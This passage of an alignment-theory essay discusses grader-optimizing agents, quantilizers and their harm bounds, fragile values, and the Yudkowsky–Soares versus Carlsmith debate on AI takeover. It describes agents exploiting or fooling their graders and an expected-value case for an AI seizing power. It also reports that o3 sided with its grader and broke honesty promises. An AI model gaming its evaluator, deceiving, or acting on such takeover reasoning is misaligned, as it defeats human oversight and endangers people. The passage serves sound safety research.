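In 2022, Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that the worst of this problem comes from designs in which one part of the system, the actor, proposes plans only to get high ratings from another part, the grader. They gave the example of a mother who can make her son care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first, the two versions of the boy behave alike. As the boy who cares about ratings gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates time spent near the teacher too highly, so he spends more time there. If he became superintelligent, he would look for whatever argument or string of symbols made his model of her give the highest possible rating. The boy who cares about hard work has no reason to look for one, because it wouldn't make him work harder.

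Almost by definition, an actor of this kind will look for inputs that fool its grader, because it wants the plan with the highest rating even if that plan exploits a mistake. But the optimizer's curse doesn't require this motive. The agent with a million plans could care only about true value and would still pick a plan with an inflated score, because it has only the scores to guide its choice. Turner and Baker accept that everyone suffers from the curse to some degree. Someone choosing among three research projects may misjudge one because of a bad mood, but the mistake will be small. They object to a search that covers every possible plan, including those that would corrupt the judge.

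Their next premise is that no grader can withstand such a search. Turner later gave a 95 percent chance that developers will fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and a 90 percent chance even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Researchers' long failure to make image classifiers robust supports him, but his figures are a forecast. Rohin Shah replied that the grader only has to be good enough that this actor can't exploit its mistakes. The grader could also have access to the reasoning behind a plan, which would make deception harder, though it's unknown by how much.

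The most disputed premise is that an agent with the right values would avoid the problem. Turner argues in a later essay that an agent that wants diamonds, and can reflect on its own thinking, will foresee that some lines of thought would trick it into bad plans. It will avoid those lines of thought because being tricked produces fewer diamonds. This seems right for errors the agent can recognize. One commenter suggested a case in which it can't. The boy who values hard work reads some popular neuroscience and asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible. Turner agreed that this could happen, and said the difference was that the boy was not searching for such mistakes.

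Shah's main objection was that the comparison unfairly allowed for flaws in the grader but not in the values. Suppose developers reward an agent for making diamonds, but sometimes mistake a picture of diamonds for the real thing. The agent may come to value pictures of diamonds, and it will then pursue them with all its ability. It has no reason to avoid this error, because pictures of diamonds are among the things it values. Similarly, the writing assistant with a small weight on flattery had no grader to fool, but it still chose the answer that was nothing but flattery.

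Turner replies that values don't work like a score to be maximized. He describes them as many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain situations, and says a person who loses a few of the habits that make up a liking for candy still likes candy. An agent like this would consider a few plans and improve them, and would never search for the plan that most strongly activates one of its values. Small errors in its values might then stay small. But the argument doesn't establish that trained agents make decisions this way. Shah adds that if an agent considers only two or three plans, its safety depends on the process that produced them.

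In a later exchange, a defender of the argument said that developers of a grader-driven agent must both give it the intended motive and build a grader it can't exploit, while developers of an agent that holds its values directly need only the motive. Shah replied that these tasks are parts of the same problem. To instil the right values, developers have to judge the agent's behaviour accurately during training, and if they can do that, they already have most of a good grader. The defender conceded that the advantage of direct values wasn't obvious, but still thought them more promising. That seems a fair assessment. An agent that isn't trying to fool its evaluator is safer than an otherwise identical one that is, but nobody has shown that directly held values are easier to get right.

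Turner also said in that discussion that he didn't expect training to produce agents that care only about a grader's output. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with their grader, which counts somewhat against his expectation. The finding suggests that the motive Turner and Baker warned against can grow in ordinary training without anyone designing it, though it doesn't show that the model cared about nothing else.

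## How much optimization it takes for a small error to matter

Designers could in principle have an agent search anywhere from not at all to comparing every possible plan. Without any search, the agent takes an ordinary plan at random and an error in its goal has no effect, but when it compares every plan, a single badly overrated one can determine which plan the agent chooses.

### Sampling from the top instead of taking the best

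In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design with an adjustable setting of this kind, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a person might carry out, weighted by how likely the person is to choose them. It ranks those plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction, q. With q = 1, it imitates the person. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the plans in the base distribution.

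The limit on the harm it can do takes two lines to prove. Let b(x) be the probability of plan x under the base distribution and h(x) the harm the plan does, which is never negative. Keeping only the top fraction q and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 divides each surviving plan's probability by q. The quantilizer's probability p(x) therefore satisfies

p(x) ≤ b(x) / q.

Multiplying both sides by h(x) and adding up over all plans gives

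expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

Suppose one plan in a million exploits an error in the goal and so gets the highest score. A maximizer always picks it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it with probability 1 in 10,000.

The limit holds however wrong the goal is, even if an adversary wrote it, because the proof doesn't depend on the goal. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

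This protection lowers the value of the chosen plan when the errors are mild. In the earlier example with a million plans and bell-curve errors, the top-scoring plan was worth 4.35, while a random plan from the top 1 percent is worth about 2.4. With heavy-tailed errors, the top-scoring plan was worth only about 0.1, but a random plan from the top 1 percent is still worth about 2.1.

A quantilizer also prevents the failure that a KL divergence penalty allows, because with q = 0.01 it can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely as before. In the earlier example, the trained model had to make its vastly overrated answers about 400 trillion times more likely.

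### How far to turn the dial

The right setting depends on how accurate the goal is on ordinary plans. Suppose its scores are wrong by an average of k under the base distribution. In the worst case, every error is an overestimate and all of them fall on the plans the quantilizer might choose, so the true value of its choice is at least the average score of those plans minus k/q. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.01, the guarantee changes with q as follows:

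| Fraction sampled (q) | Average score | Largest possible overestimate (k/q) | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.03 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 10.0 | −6.6 |

The guarantee is highest when q is near 0.03. If the goal were 100 times more accurate on ordinary plans, the best q would be about 0.0004, so the agent could safely be about 70 times as selective.

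Jeremy Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes choosing q in roughly this way. Developers would test the learned goal on examples kept out of training and use the result to limit how strongly the agent selects. One reader warned that developers will always be tempted to let the agent optimize a little more, since each small increase seems to do little damage, and that they may notice only afterwards that they have gone too far.

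### What the bound takes for granted

A quantilizer's base distribution has to be safe already. If one ordinary plan in 200 is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose a disastrous plan up to half the time. One worry is that an agent will hand its work to a stronger optimizer. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unusual in its base distribution. But engineers now build optimizing systems routinely. If one plan in 100 involved building a maximizer, and those plans scored best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would always choose one of them.

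Risk also adds up over repeated choices. An agent that makes 10,000 separate choices, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, has a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. Quantilizing each step of a single plan can be worse. If the agent picks from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps, a particular sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution, even though every step looks ordinary. Quantilizing over whole sequences avoids this but requires a way to sample and rank them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming that the harms from different decisions are independent.

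Hidden benefits can also mask hidden harms. Suppose half of people's usual plans include precautions worth 100, the other half do damage of 100, and the score counts neither. The average hidden effect is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. But if the damaging half scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 samples only from that half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that the guarantee still holds if hidden benefits have a known upper limit. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

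Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. A one-legged robot, for example, earned points for leaning forward when its real task was to hop forward. In all three, the full optimizer exploited the flaw and did worse at the real task than the quantilizers. But quantilizing clearly beat imitation only in the robot task, and only at q = 0.01. It did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and in video pinball, although the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

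It isn't clear how anyone would build a quantilizer from a modern AI system. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the design more of a theoretical tool than a practical one, and a participant in a discussion of risk-averse AI published by Forethought called training a quantilizer an open problem.

### Similar values under mild and extreme pursuit

The 2009 claim that value is fragile was about futures shaped by a goal that lacks part of human morality. Carlsmith sets out the reasoning that would extend it to slightly wrong goals in general. Two similar value functions agree about the outcomes people normally encounter, but a very powerful optimizer searches a far larger space, where they no longer agree. The fact that an outcome is best by one function is then no evidence of its worth by the other, so its expected worth is that of a random outcome, and to most people a random arrangement of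 matter is worth nothing.

Carlsmith points out that this argument is not conclusive, because its defenders need to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. The million-plan example shows that it doesn't always break down, since errors that followed a bell curve caused little loss no matter how many plans were searched.

The same reasoning seems to apply to differences between people's values. Yudkowsky thinks a future in which people live in machines that feed them pleasant illusions would be nearly worthless, but some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome it. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each find the other's ideal universe worthless. Either people should fear one another's values almost as much as an AI's, or something makes small differences less dangerous. The best reply is that AI systems differ from people much more than people differ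 from one another. That is plausible, but it turns a claim about slight errors into a claim about large ones.

Carlsmith (2024) thinks that very different values can lead to very different outcomes even without extreme pursuit. People pursuing ordinary human aims make few paperclips, and even a half-hearted paperclip-maximizer does little for people. But an AI with slightly odd ideas of helpfulness and honesty would probably behave much like one with the usual ideas, unless it pursued them hard in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith therefore thinks similar values diverge badly only when they are pursued to some extreme, but leaves open how extreme.

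In the earlier writing assistant example, comparing just two answers was enough to lose everything when one of them was extreme. This suggests that an agent can reach an extreme option without comparing many. A quantilizer helps both with large numbers of options and with extreme ones, because it is also unlikely to pick a plan that is very rare in its base distribution.

An AI that only slightly prefers a world it controls to one run by people could still have reason to seize power if it is almost certain to succeed. Suppose it values the world it controls at 100, the human-run world at 99 and a failed takeover at 0. It gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. If it values the human-run world at 10, a chance above 10 percent is enough. Fragile values are therefore not always needed to explain a takeover, but they are one reason an AI might value the human-run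 world so little that it would try even when success is doubtful.

### The argument that alien drives are fatal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect the pursuit to be extreme and the errors to be large. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

1. Current methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training.
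2. The world that such a system would most want is worth almost nothing to people.
3. A superintelligent system could take over the world and reshape it to get what it most wants.
4. So if anyone builds one with current methods, the future will be worth almost nothing to people.

Yudkowsky no longer relies on the example of an AI that has every human value but one. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that current methods are too crude for "that kind of close miss". He expects training to get some parts of the goal roughly right on familiar cases, but he expects the highest-scoring outcomes to fall outside those cases and look nothing like what the developers hoped for. In the terms used earlier, this is an extremal error.

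Against the first premise, Carlsmith argues that language models learn human concepts such as honesty early, from vast amounts of human writing. Early humans, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have shaped them to pursue. As of November 2025, he had also seen no clear case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal. But an AI can understand a concept without caring about it, and Carlsmith still finds the premise plausible. He also mostly accepts the second premise for long-range goals under extreme optimization.

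Carlsmith's main disagreement is over whether AI systems will have open-ended goals, and whether those goals will decide what they do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that among many complicated drives, at least one is likely to be open-ended, so the AI will always want more resources. The arithmetic supports this. If each of 50 drives independently had a 5 percent chance of being open-ended, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one was. Carlsmith replies that an AI might have few drives, for example if it cares only about reward. He adds that other drives, such as an aversion to deceiving people or to a failed takeover, could outweigh an open-ended one. This second point is much weaker if a takeover would be easy and the AI had many ways to attempt it.

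Carlsmith takes more seriously the possibility that developers will build strong optimizers on purpose, because customers want systems that pursue long-range goals persistently. A business might want an AI to plan years ahead, but it has little reason to want one that plans for all future galaxies. Many useful jobs, such as monitoring other AIs, need only short-range goals. Still, he concedes that some systems will have to pursue long-range ones.

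Yudkowsky has also argued that capable agents will become maximizers on their own, since an agent with inconsistent preferences can be led through a series of trades that leaves it poorer. An agent that refuses to lie at each moment, even if it will lie more later as a result, doesn't maximize any single goal over time. Carlsmith answers that its preferences can still be consistent at each moment, and that the losses from such trades may be small compared with everything else that affects success. He accepts, though, that an AI that won't break the law will sometimes earn less than one that will, so a strong drive to earn money pushes it toward breaking the law.

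### Refusing bad actions instead of seeking the best world

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, argues that developers need systems that follow instructions and reject actions such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, not a goal that is safe to optimize without limit. A system has to do this only in the situations it actually meets and at the level of ability it has. If it misjudges some other case, or behaves oddly without seeking power, people can survive the mistake.

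He also thinks that such a system can tolerate more error than a maximizer. A network can recognize cats in new photographs without knowing what the most cat-like possible image would be. Similarly, an AI might learn "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some strange cases. It could still refuse the same dangerous lies as an honest AI. Even an AI that sought the most schmonest possible action would have no obvious reason to take over the world, whereas almost any long-range goal gives an agent a reason to seek power.

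The best objection is that a rule no longer works as a simple classifier when a planner looks for ways around it. Suppose a rule against harmful plans wrongly accepts one in a million of them, and harmful plans are the most profitable. A randomly chosen harmful plan almost never passes, but a planner that searches millions for the most profitable one the rule allows will find an exception. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. Carlsmith agrees that it is a serious problem, as is giving the rule enough weight without making the AI useless.

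Carlsmith's partial answer is that if an AI pursues a distant outcome only because it is following instructions, a weaker commitment to instructions also weakens the pursuit, so the AI becomes less useful before it becomes dangerous. This wouldn't help if the drive towards outcomes were separate from the rules. A reader of his essay expected it to be separate, because developers mostly train AI systems to achieve results, and the rules might be only an outer layer around a planner aimed at those results.

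The two sides also disagree about how unfamiliar the dangerous situations will be. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to face unfamiliar situations constantly, because it has more options than it had in training. Carlsmith hopes that developers can raise an AI's abilities only while it has no chance to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to make a superintelligence behave, and wants earlier, weaker systems to help find an alternative.

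### What each view implies for random and directed errors

For a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of plans, the effect of an error depends on whether it makes harmful plans score well. If harm is unrelated to the score, the expected harm is the same at every q. If a directed error puts all the harmful plans at the top, q = 0.01 can multiply the expected harm by 100. Random noise falls between these two cases, since any search favours plans whose scores are too high by chance.

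On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, the cause of the error should matter little once the system optimizes hard enough, but this doesn't follow from geometry alone. On the quarter-circle frontier from earlier, a perfect maximizer with an alignment of 0.995 gets 99.5 percent of the best possible value, whatever caused the mismatch. The cause matters more when some attributes can fall very far, because a directed error can remove an attribute's weight entirely, which small random noise almost never does.

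Carlsmith's proposal should cope better with random errors than with directed ones. Suppose an AI's rules wrongly accept 1 percent of harmful plans, at random. If ten harmful plans would help with its task, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10 percent. If there are 1,000, it is nearly 100 percent, which is why he wants developers to restrict an AI's options as well as its motives. Now suppose training has rewarded finished tasks slightly more than honesty. The rules will then tend to wrongly accept plans that help finish tasks, and the planner will look for those plans first, so even ten options may be too many. The late version of o3 usually broke its promise of honesty when it believed that graders reward finished tasks, which suggests that ordinary training can produce this kind of error.
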